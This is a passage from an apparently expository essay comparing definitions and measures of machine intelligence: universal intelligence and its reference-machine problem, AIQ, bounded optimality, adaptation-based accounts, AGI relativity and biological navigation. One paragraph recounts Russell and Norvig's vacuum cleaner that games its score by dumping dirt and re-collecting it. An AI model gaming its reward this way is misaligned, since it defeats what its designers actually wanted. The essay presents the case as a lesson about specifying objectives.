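Agent A ranks higher, although B has the better plain average (0.75 against 0.5), because the guessing game weighs 128 times as much as the maze. On another machine the lengths could be the other way round, with 10 bits for the guessing game and 3 for the maze:

Υ(A) = 0.00098 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0134

Υ(B) = 0.00098 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.9 ≈ 0.1131

Now B scores more than eight times as high as A, and neither agent has done anything differently.

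A standard theorem limits how much K can differ between two machines. Each machine can simulate the other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of that program. A few hundred bits make little difference when a string's K is in the billions. In the formula for Υ, however, K is an exponent, so even a small change can matter. The reversal above required a change of only seven bits.

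### What Leike and Hutter proved

In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could affect how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter showed that the definition itself does not keep the effect small. Their slightly different version of the measure discounts later rewards instead of capping the total and includes some additional environments, but its scores still lie between 0 and 1.

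Their first result concerns AIXI, which is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible. For any AIXI built on one reference machine, it is possible to choose another machine on which that AIXI scores arbitrarily close to 0 while the best agents score arbitrarily close to 1.

We can prove this for a margin of 0.001 by supposing that AIXI's first action is "left" and constructing an environment where starting with "left" brings a reward of 0 for ever and starting with anything else brings a reward of 1 for ever. We then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and divides the remaining 0.001 among all environments in the old proportions. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

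Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of reference machine gives it an intelligence score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing.

Finally, they held the measure fixed and changed the machine on which AIXI was built, giving AIXI a "dogmatic prior", a strong initial belief that departing from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI expects the routine to yield a little reward, it never departs from it, and so never gets evidence that the belief is false. With a bad enough routine, AIXI's score comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

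Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". This is slightly stronger than the theorems justify, since they show that bad reference machines exist but not that sensible ones rank agents differently. Once someone has fixed the machine, the ranking is definite. But Legg and Hutter were wrong to present the measure as free of subjective criteria, because someone still has to decide which environments matter most, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for abilities when they gave ten of them equal weight.

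### The defenders' replies

Most of the replies predate Leike and Hutter's paper, because researchers had anticipated the problem. One reply is to use a natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting its complexity, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions picking the machine with the fewest internal states. Such limits would exclude many contrived machines, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that singles out one machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can imitate each other, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring short translation programs doesn't solve the problem either. By Leike and Hutter's bound, the machine behind a dogmatic prior with a margin of 0.001 needs only ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The requirement also needs an initial reference machine.

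Another reply is that experience corrects a bad starting point. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only when predicting from short sequences, and that one can avoid this problem by supplying enough data in advance as prior knowledge. This works for prediction because the predictor's beliefs don't affect the data it receives. But an agent's actions partly determine its data, and the dogmatic AIXI avoids exactly the actions that would correct its beliefs. Leike and Hutter discuss adding extra exploration, but the known method requires actions that the agent expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration would also improve only the agent, and the measure would still depend just as much on the choice of machine.

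Legg and Veness gave a more practical reply. They accepted that bad reference machines exist, but argued that a fairly simple and natural one should still produce a useful test. Experiments can check whether it does. Other researchers avoid the problem by defining intelligence only relative to a stated context, instead of summing over all environments.

### Why nobody can compute the measure

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find K for an environment, we would have to check that no shorter program produces it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, each with infinitely many rounds.

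Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, which nobody can check completely. If they required only that it pass certain tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Benchmarks have the same weakness when developers optimise for the score. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer an ideal that researchers can only approximate, and two groups soon tried to do so.

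### The anytime intelligence test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design a test for any person, animal or machine. They objected to the weights as well as to the incomputability. By their estimate, the 16 or so environments with programs of up to four bits would carry about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was poor at very simple things would score badly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine the score almost completely. Many simple environments are also useless in a test, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

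Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K with a measure that adds the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time to the length of its program. They consider only a limited number of rounds, which makes the measure computable. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the expected average reward of an agent that acts at random must be 0 in every environment. An agent must also always be able to affect its future rewards, however badly it has done so far.

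This requirement would exclude the environment that Leike and Hutter later used against AIXI, in which the first action determined everything that followed. The ranking would still depend on the reference machine. The guessing game and the maze could both meet every condition, but whichever had the shorter program on one machine could have the longer program on another.

The test can also account for physical time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that if speed did not matter, building an intelligent system would look easier than it is, because exhaustive search would be enough. But an agent scored by its average reward over a fixed period could exploit the scoring by acting at random until it got lucky and then stopping. To prevent this, they count fewer of an agent's rewards the longer it stays idle.

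The test begins with very simple environments and very short time slots, then makes the environments more complex and the slots longer to suit the agent's level. An examiner can stop it at any time and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoid calculating K by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. Each extra bit halves the chance of getting a particular program, so simple environments turn up more often without anyone having to weight them. The AIQ is the agent's average reward over the sample:

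AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here N is the number of programs in the sample, pᵢ is one of them, and V̂ is the total reward the agent received in one trial with pᵢ.

They chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands, as their reference machine and added a command that produces a random symbol. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. They ran each of the others twice, once with all rewards reversed, so that a random agent would score zero.

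Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 samples. With 100,000 rounds per trial, the scores followed the order they had expected. From lowest to highest, the agents were a random agent, one that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. MC-AIXI did worse in shorter trials because it learns slowly. Changing the number of symbols, the order of the data or the limit on computation did not qualitatively change the results.

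This is some evidence that a simple machine gives sensible rankings, but all the variants were versions of BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have only one data point. The agents were also mostly refinements of one another, so their ranking is probably less sensitive to the choice of machine than a ranking of agents with different strengths, like A and B in the worked example.

The experiment also shows that very simple environments dominate much less in practice than the 95% estimate suggests, at least after testers have discarded the pointless programs. Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more, and many with around 30 symbols looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

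Legg and Veness, who did not test people themselves, cite a related test in which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found that people did no better than basic Q-learning in small, randomly structured environments. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than humans. Universal intelligence could have the same problem, because people are good at dealing with the physical world, which would take a long program to describe on a simple machine and so would get little weight. Legg and Veness consider building three-dimensional space and elementary physics into the reference machine, so that the weights would be closer to how often each challenge occurs in real life. People would probably score better, but largely because somebody had chosen a machine that suits them.

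### Dividing by resources

In October 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an informal definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. "Cross-domain" corresponds to Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can learn to build both. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, calls Legg and Hutter's version the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the system.

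Optimisation power measures how rare it is for a possible outcome to be at least as good as the one the system achieved. If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the system has achieved 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Blind trial and error would need about 1,024 attempts to match it, which is roughly 0.01 bits per attempt, while a designer who needed ten attempts would achieve 1 bit per attempt. For a target of one in a million, about 20 bits, blind search achieves only 0.00002 bits per attempt.

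Dividing by resources separates insight from brute search. Evolution produced the bee and the beaver, but only through millions of real trials, so Yudkowsky considers it extremely unintelligent. Block's lookup table would score close to zero because it needs so much storage, whereas Legg and Hutter are willing to call it intelligent.

The division also has odd results. Legg and Hutter's rat would be more intelligent than a person with the same abilities. A program on a phone would score higher than a supercomputer that was better at everything but used a thousand times as much computing power, although most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent and the phone more efficient. Legg and Hutter regard efficiency as a key goal of AI research, but not as part of what intelligence means.

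Dividing by resources also requires a single figure for them, but time, energy, memory and data have no common unit. Results rarely improve in proportion to resources, so the same system could get a different ratio depending on how much the tester gave it. Yudkowsky's alternative, dividing by earlier optimisation, is no easier to measure, but it would count the work of Deep Blue's programmers against Deep Blue.

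## Intelligence as adaptive decisions relative to an objective and a context

Universal intelligence ranks agents across every computable environment, but the ranking depends on the choice of reference machine. The objective-and-context account makes such choices part of the definition. On this account, a system has no defined level of intelligence until someone specifies the objective, conditions and resources. Its intelligence is then how well its decisions serve the objective in that context, and how well they adapt when the objective or context changes.

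### Two delivery programs

Suppose a delivery company tries two route-planning programs on the same round of parcels. Program A gives priority to fast roads, checks traffic reports and replans on the way. Program B calculates the most economical route before the van leaves and doesn't change it. The invented figures below are for a day with every road open and a day with a bridge closed.

| | Program A | Program B |
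|---|---|---|
| Roads open, time | 100 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Roads open, fuel | 12 litres | 9 litres |
| Bridge closed, time | 130 minutes | 170 minutes |
| Bridge closed, fuel | 13 litres | 15 litres |

With the roads open, A is better if the company wants to save time, and B is better if it wants to save fuel. When the bridge closes, B sends the van to it and then back on a long detour, so A becomes better for both goals.

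If the bridge is closed on a fraction *p* of days, A uses an average of 12 + *p* litres a day and B uses 9 + 6*p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.6, so a company that cares only about fuel should choose B unless the bridge is closed on more than 60% of days. Neither program is better in general, but the company can rank them once it has specified its objective and how often the bridge closes.

Neither program can change its objective, either. A takes the fast roads even when the company wants to save fuel. Suppose a program C reads the objective before planning. On open roads, it takes 104 minutes when asked to save time and uses 9.3 litres when asked to save fuel. C doesn't beat A on time or B on fuel, but it comes within 4% of the best result on both objectives, while B is 20% slower than A, and A burns a third more fuel than B. C therefore makes the most intelligent decisions across the two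 objectives together.

### Rational agents

The best-known version of this account comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines a rational agent as one that always chooses the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure, given its built-in knowledge and everything it has perceived so far. A rational action can still turn out badly, as when a man crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is hit by a door that fell off a passing airliner.

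The chapter's main example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It cleans its current square if it is dirty, and otherwise moves to the other square. Suppose the cleaner earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. Then no agent has a higher expected score, so the cleaner is rational.

Now suppose the cleaner loses a point for each move. If both squares start dirty, it needs three steps to clean them and then moves back and forth for the remaining 997. It earns 1,998 points for clean squares, loses 998 for its moves, and finishes with 1,000. An agent that stopped once both squares were clean would finish with 1,997. The cleaner behaves the same way under both scoring rules, but its behaviour is rational only under the original one.

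### Bounded optimality

Perfectly rational agents can't exist outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that always found the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find it. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging whole programs instead of single actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program for its machine:

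*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**)

Here *M* is the machine, *l* is any program that *M* can run, and **E** is the set of environments the agent may face, each with a probability. V is the average utility of what happens when *M* runs *l* in those environments, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest V. Russell points out in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs. At least one of them must therefore be the best, so it is always possible to meet the definition.

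In one example, Russell and Subramanian compare three decision procedures that an automatic mail sorter might use. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their decisions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. With eight seconds per letter, the sorter should use the seven-second procedure, and with six seconds it should use the five-second one. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the seven-second procedure has a 30% chance of finishing before it arrives, so its average value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure has a 50% chance, so its average value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The best procedure therefore depends on the deadline, even when the letters and the machine stay the same.

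Yudkowsky's ratio of optimisation to resources needed a common unit for time, memory and energy. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because it fixes each resource at the amount the machine has.

### Minds that fit their environments

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had made a similar argument about people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one limited to the information and computing capacity of real organisms in the environments where they live. Such agents often "satisfice", meaning they stop searching at the first option that meets a standard they set. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the environment as one blade and the decision-maker's abilities as the other.

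The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed this into ecological rationality, the idea that a simple rule is rational if it suits the environment. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land. The rule works very well for a ball already high in the air but is useless for almost everything else.

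The psychologist Robert Sternberg applied the same thinking to differences between people. He defines "successful intelligence" as the ability to achieve one's goals in life, within one's society, by using strengths and making up for weaknesses. People can do this by adapting to their environment, changing it or moving to a better one. Sternberg cites Brazilian street children who can do the arithmetic they need to run a business but fail at similar sums in school. He judges people by their own goals, whereas Russell and Subramanian's utility function comes from outside the agent and defines the designer's problem.

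### Wang and Bennett on adaptation

Wang's definition requires an intelligent system to adapt while its knowledge and resources are insufficient for its tasks. This insufficiency has three parts. The system has finite processing power. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value with delay. It is also open, so it must deal reasonably with tasks beyond its current skills. This requirement is stricter than merely having limited resources, because it rules out coping by accepting only the tasks the system can already do.

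Wang uses "adaptation" to mean a system's attempt to use its experience to prepare for the future within its own lifetime, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A route planner that has learned that the ring road is quick on Fridays is adapting when it chooses that road, even on a Friday when an accident blocks it. Wang accepts that a fixed routine is simpler and more efficient when the environment hardly changes and that nothing works when it changes unpredictably, so intelligence is useful between these extremes.

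Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, starts from Wang's definition but objects to rating software alone. If *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and *f*₃ the environment that decides whether the behaviour succeeds, the result is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)). Changing the hardware or environment can turn success into failure even if the software stays the same. Bennett therefore treats body, environment and goals as parts of one task, and calls system A more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes, plus others. In Bennett's view, this comparison also covers how much data and energy a system needs to adapt.

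Bennett defines an AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gaining knowledge against using it.

Bennett's comparison often gives no ranking. On open roads, only program A can finish the round in 110 minutes, and only program B can finish it on ten litres. Each completes a task that the other cannot, so neither is more adaptable.

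### Does an intelligent system have to keep learning?

These accounts differ most over systems that no longer learn. Suppose a company trains a route planner on years of traffic data and then freezes it, and the planner still gives excellent routes across the whole region. It may well be the best program for its machine and roads, which would make it bounded-optimal.

Russell and Norvig are more cautious. They allow that an agent with complete knowledge of its environment doesn't need to learn, but they call such agents fragile. If someone takes away the ball of dung that a dung beetle is about to plug its nest with, the beetle mimes plugging the entrance anyway. A sphex wasp leaves a caterpillar by its burrow while it checks inside. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and never changes its plan, even after dozens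 of repetitions.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's problem-solving score at time *t*, S(*t*), from the rate at which experience changes that score, S′(*t*). Wang calls the score skill and the rate intelligence. Wang considers a constant ability the opposite of intelligence, so the frozen planner has none. If it scores 90 every month while another planner climbs from 40 to 70 in three months, the other planner is more intelligent because it gains ten points a month and the frozen planner gains none. A single test at the end would measure only skill and rank the frozen planner higher, 90 to 70.

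The rate of improvement can also mislead. A planner that already scores 98 out of 100 can hardly improve, however well it learns, so a low rate might mean either that it can't learn or that it has little room left to improve on the test. Testers have to use unfamiliar tasks to find out which.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, think Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. "Resilient Experts" rarely lack the knowledge they need. Bees, for instance, navigate by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of their own movements, so they can nearly always find their way. "Fragile Geniuses" do impressive work but cope badly with uncertainty, like a brilliant composer who can't reliably get food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin recommend giving task success more weight in the definition.

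Wang could answer that bees learn their landmarks and composers learn to compose, so both have adapted at some point. This answer works less well for an expert born knowing everything it needs. Someone who considers such an expert intelligent has to give up Wang's definition, or at least add skill to it.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes adaptive systems as a stage between narrow AI and AGI, and requires three things of them over a given range of tasks:

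1. The system performs about as well as one that people have tuned for each task.
2. The settings that people choose for it stay the same from task to task.
3. The system reconfigures itself for each task, using what it has worked out about that task.

Kriuk added the third clause to exclude a huge fixed program that learned every task during training, which Kriuk calls pretrained rather than adaptive. The clause doesn't require permanent changes, so a system that learns from examples in its instructions can satisfy it. Kriuk concedes that no current system fully meets all three clauses.

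Kriuk also offers an adaptivity index:

α = (1 − *h*/*h*_max) × ρ

Here *h* is the number of settings that people must choose per task, *h*_max is the number for a hand-tuned system, and ρ is performance relative to that system. A planner that needs 5 settings per city instead of 50 and performs 95% as well scores (1 − 5/50) × 0.95 = 0.855. But the frozen planner would score 0.95 if it needed no settings and also performed 95% as well, even though the third clause excludes it. The index measures independence from human tuning, which a system can have without adapting.

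### AGI as a relation

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the account a formal version. An agent A is never an AGI by itself, but only relative to four things:

AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B)

Here 𝒯 is a family of tasks, μ is the probability of meeting each task, Π is the performance measure, and B is a budget of computing power, memory, samples, time and tool use. For the two delivery programs, μ would include how often the bridge closes, and Π would be in minutes or litres.

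The agent must satisfy nine conditions. One is breadth, which requires a set score on all but a small fraction of the tasks drawn from μ. The agent must also adapt to new tasks, benefit from earlier ones, combine tasks, withstand small changes to them, pursue high-level goals, gain from using tools, judge its chances of success accurately, and respect constraints.

Some of the formulas don't match their purpose. The adaptivity formula requires only that the agent be competent after some number of updates, so an agent that was competent from the start and never changes satisfies it. The tool-use formula requires tools to raise the agent's average score by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.05, an agent that already averages 0.97 out of 1 can't improve enough to count as an AGI.

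Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. Neither is a reasonable test of generality, so experiments are still needed to find out how much the result varies between reasonable distributions.

In the non-invariance theorem, Majumdar concludes that if the agent fails any task, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution μ can mean it no longer qualifies as AGI. The proof adds just enough of the failed task to μ to break the breadth condition, but it assumes that the change is larger than the failure rate the condition tolerates, so it doesn't support "arbitrarily small".

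Suppose a planner is allowed to fail on up to 5% of jobs and actually fails on 2%. If a random 4% of its jobs are replaced with jobs it can't do, its failure rate rises to 0.96 × 2% + 4% ≈ 5.9%, and it no longer qualifies. If only 3% are replaced, the rate is about 4.9% and it still qualifies. In general, no change that shifts three percentage points of probability or less can push this planner over the limit. Only an agent already at its limit is as fragile as Majumdar claims.

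Another theorem, which states that universal robustness is impossible, has a similar flaw. Majumdar argues that an agent is not robust if some permitted change to the tasks makes it perform noticeably worse on any nonzero share of them. This follows only if the robustness condition allows no failures. If it allows failures on 5% of tasks, an agent that does worse on 1% still satisfies it.

### Can a computer certify an AGI?

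Majumdar also argues that even with all four parts of the index fixed, no program could correctly decide for every agent whether it is an AGI. An agent therefore couldn't reliably certify itself or an improved successor. The argument rests on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that if some programs have a certain kind of input-output behaviour and others don't, no general procedure can correctly sort all programs by whether they have it. One reason is that a program might behave well only after finishing a computation that may never end, and nobody has a general method for telling whether it will finish.

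Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have a time budget. A tester can stop any agent when its time runs out and count an unfinished task as a failure. If there is a finite number of tasks and the tester can simulate them all, the tester can in principle check the agent on every one. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program. Someone might still prove that a particular agent qualifies, so the theorem doesn't rule out AI systems that check their own successors.

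Checking every task would take too long, so testers have to sample. If a planner failed on 5% of jobs or more, it would complete 59 randomly drawn jobs in a row less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Completing them all is therefore good evidence of breadth. Majumdar argues that no finite set of observations can determine whether a planner has this breadth for every possible distribution. This is true of borderline cases, since no practical sample could distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 5.0001%, but a few hundred jobs easily distinguish 1% from 10%.

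Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors". If intelligence is defined relative to an objective and a context, this criticism applies only to predictions that don't specify them. A forecast that by 2030 some system will meet stated standards on a stated set of jobs, within a stated budget, has a definite meaning and may turn out to be true.

### The thermostat

A thermostat receives information and acts on it to serve an objective. If intelligence only means serving an objective in a context, a thermostat that always keeps the room at 20 degrees seems perfectly intelligent.

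In a similar example from their chapter, Russell and Norvig say that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand it. They reserve AI for systems with significant computing resources whose environments require non-trivial decisions. This excludes the thermostat, but "significant" and "non-trivial" are vague.

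The second half of the definition, about objective and context, gives a better answer. If the owner wants to halve the heating bill, or will be away until Sunday, the thermostat does what it did before. It does very well at one objective in one context, but badly when either changes. Wang would say it has no intelligence, because its ability never changes, and others could say it has a very small amount.

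### Measuring intelligence on this account

Testers should first state the tasks and how often each occurs, how they score the results, what the system knows beforehand, and its limits on time, memory, energy and tools. They should then change one of these at a time. With a route planner, for example, they could set a new objective on the same roads, close some roads while keeping the objective, or halve the planning time. After each change, they should record the score immediately and again after some practice, to separate how well the system's existing decisions carry over from how quickly it adapts.

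The result is a profile. Suppose the best known results with the bridge closed are 125 minutes and 12 litres, and the best with the roads open are those of A and B. Dividing the best result by each program's own gives these scores:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Roads open, time | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Roads open, fuel | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bridge closed, time | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Bridge closed, fuel | 0.92 | 0.80 |

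A averages 0.91 and B averages 0.84, but a company that cares about fuel and seldom finds the bridge closed would be wrong to choose A for its higher average. The average gives equal weight to four situations, some of which matter more to the company than others.

Systems that each have only a profile can still be compared within any one index. A system that scores at least as high as another on every line, and higher on some, is also better however the lines are weighted. Wang accepts that many pairs will have no ranking. If a number is needed, Wang suggests the percentage of comparable systems that a system outperforms, which would change as new systems appear. Wang considers no single test conclusive, because the choice of problems always introduces some bias.

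Wang also thinks that no benchmark can meaningfully compare systems built on very different ideas of intelligence. This goes too far, since the delivery company can compare any two programs that can plan its round, whatever their developers believed about intelligence. But the objection is partly right. If one laboratory's system leads on half the lines of the profile and a rival's leads on the other half, the account doesn't determine which is closer to AGI until someone decides how much weight each line gets.

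### Who chooses the objective?

Someone also has to choose the objective, and can easily choose a bad one. In their chapter, Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up. It can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig advise designers to score the result they want, such as a clean floor, rather than the behaviour they expect to produce it.

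People often can't state what they want. *The Essence of Intelligence is Appropriate Action*, a January 2026 talk by Poole and Mackworth, gives the example of Google Maps, which offers routes that avoid tolls or motorways but has no setting for the most scenic route or one that avoids your mother's home. Systems based on language models let users ask for anything, but users don't know what to say. Objectives can also conflict. With the roads open, program A saves 20 minutes but burns three extra litres of fuel, so it is the better choice only if a minute is worth more than 0.15 litres, which no fact about either program can settle.

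Other people's interests make the choice harder. Poole and Mackworth describe a town deciding how much to spend on reducing the smell from a new sewage plant. The neighbours want the least smelly system, while the majority, who live elsewhere, want the cheapest. Poole and Mackworth call choosing values, and finding a fair way to establish preferences, "a major non-technical challenge".

Defenders of the account can reply that every measure of intelligence involves such choices, and that stating the objective at least lets others dispute it. That reply works for measurement, but it doesn't settle whether a system is itself intelligent if all its objectives come from somebody else. Bennett holds that a body already implies goals, and rejects the separation between a system and its objective. The navigational account goes further and traces objectives to a system's own survival.

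## Intelligence as navigation for survival

A bacterium swims towards sugar, and without food it dies. Nobody gave it this objective, in the way that an owner gives a route planner a destination. Some biologists think that all intelligence began as the ability to reach conditions in which an organism can survive. The navigational account extends this idea to intelligence in general, and from physical places to possible states of any kind.

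### Problem spaces

A problem space is the set of states a system can be in and the moves between them. In chess, the states are arrangements of the pieces and the moves are those the rules allow. Newell and Simon developed the idea in 1972 to describe how people solve such problems. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (2022), Fields and Levin extend it to living things of every size. A cell moves through a space of possible patterns of gene activity by turning genes up or down. An embryo moves through a space of possible body shapes as it grows, and an animal walking to a pond moves through ordinary physical space. Fields and Levin propose that cognition is competent navigation of any such space, whatever the navigator is made of.

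They suggest that evolution first developed ways to navigate older spaces, such as chemistry and gene activity, and then reused them for movement. Cells regulated both long before any animal had muscles, and nervous systems still use many of the same mechanisms, including ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. The slime mould *Physarum* solves problems by growing in particular directions, so it moves by changing shape. In mice, the hippocampus, a brain region, mainly stores memories of places, while in people it also stores memories of events. This history makes it plausible that thinking grew out of navigation, but shared mechanisms don't prove that all thinking still works this way.

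The standard of competence comes from a definition usually credited to the psychologist William James: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives the example of a thirsty person, who might open a fridge, ask a waiter or drink from a river. Someone stranded on an island might light a fire to attract a passing ship. Pezzulo and Levin find the same flexibility in newts' kidneys, where a ring of eight to ten cells normally forms the wall of each small tube. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer form the ring. When the cells are enormous, a single one bends round on itself and leaves a hole down the middle. This produces the same tube by a different process, bending one cell instead of joining several.

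*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (Levin, 2022) treats this kind of ability as a matter of degree, with no sharp line between systems that have it and those that don't.

### Flatworms in barium

The best-known evidence for navigation outside physical space comes from planarian flatworms, which can regrow a lost head. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) summarises a 2019 experiment in which Emmons-Bell and colleagues kept flatworms in a solution of barium, which blocks the potassium channels that nerve cells depend on. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue began to form after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water they had lost this tolerance, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within 24 hours, so the tolerance had not come from a permanent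 genetic change.

The new heads differed from ordinary heads in the activity of about 2,700 gene sequences, roughly 2% of the total. Flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, so they are unlikely to have evolved a specific response to it. Fields and Levin also rule out trial and error, in which cells change at random until one survives and repopulates the head, because flatworm cells don't multiply fast enough. They suggest that the cells may respond to something more general than barium, such as a change in the voltage across their membranes, which they had already evolved a way to handle.

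A physiologist could accept all this without mentioning navigation. Barium disturbs the voltage, and feedback changes the activity of certain genes until the voltage recovers. The navigational reading adds a question about how the cells reach a workable combination among so many, and suggests experiments that could answer it. If the cells are good navigators, worms should also cope with other unfamiliar poisons, and should find a second solution when an experimenter blocks the usual one, whereas a single built-in remedy would fail when blocked. Emmons-Bell and colleagues found that blocking one type of channel, TRPM, removed the acquired resistance, but this doesn't tell us whether the worms could have found another solution in time.

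*Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026) examined how much individual worms differ. It compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six intact worms and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water. The worms regrown in water showed which changes come from regrowth itself, a control that the 2019 study lacked. The barium worms differed from the intact ones in the activity of 132 genes, and 42 of these also differed in the worms regrown from tails. Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two may have found a second solution, but two worms are too few to be sure.

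Most of the worms therefore reached much the same state, as we would expect whether they were good navigators or had one built-in remedy. Kapsetaki and colleagues sampled only worms that had fully regenerated, so any that took an unsuccessful path and died would be missing. They also measured each worm only once, at the end, so their results could not show the path each worm took.

### Going round a fence

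Navigation is harder when the route to a goal first leads away from it. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* illustrates this with a dog whose goal is on the other side of a fence. To make the example concrete, suppose the yard is seven squares wide and three deep, and the fence fills the middle five squares of the middle row. The dog stands at the centre of the front row, and its food is at the centre of the back row. The dog can move one square at a time, but not diagonally. If we ignore the fence, the food is two squares away.

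A dog that only takes steps that bring it closer to the food will never reach it, because the only such step is straight ahead and the fence blocks it. To go round the fence, the dog needs three steps sideways, two forwards and three back towards the middle. Its distance from the food starts at 2 and, after each step, is 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it is no closer than it was at the start until the seventh step. If it planned only six steps ahead and chose the position nearest the food, it would stay where it was.

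Testers can measure this kind of foresight by lengthening the fence until the dog fails to get around it. Adding one square to each end of the fence means the dog has to plan two steps further ahead.

Something similar happens in the space of body shapes. When experimenters scramble a tadpole's face, the tadpole still develops into a largely normal frog. Its eyes and jaws take unusual paths to their proper places, and sometimes overshoot and come back.

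### Scoring a search against chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin measure how well a system navigates by comparing it with a blind search of the same space:

*K* = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the average time, energy or number of steps needed to reach the goal by random moves, and τ_agent is the average the agent needs. An agent no better than chance scores 0, and each extra point means the agent is ten times more efficient. Unlike Yudkowsky's optimisation power, *K* depends on the time, energy or steps needed to reach an outcome rather than on how rare the outcome is.

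In the yard, the fence leaves a ring of 16 free squares, each with two neighbours. A dog choosing between them at random would take 8 × 8 = 64 steps on average to reach the food. The dog that goes straight round takes eight, so its score is log₁₀(64/8) ≈ 0.9. The dog that only takes steps that bring it closer to the food never arrives, so it does worse than the random one.

The score depends heavily on how blind search is defined. If the random dog chose its first step by chance but never turned back, it would go round the ring in eight steps, and the clever dog would score log₁₀(8/8) = 0. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that *K* is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random searcher.

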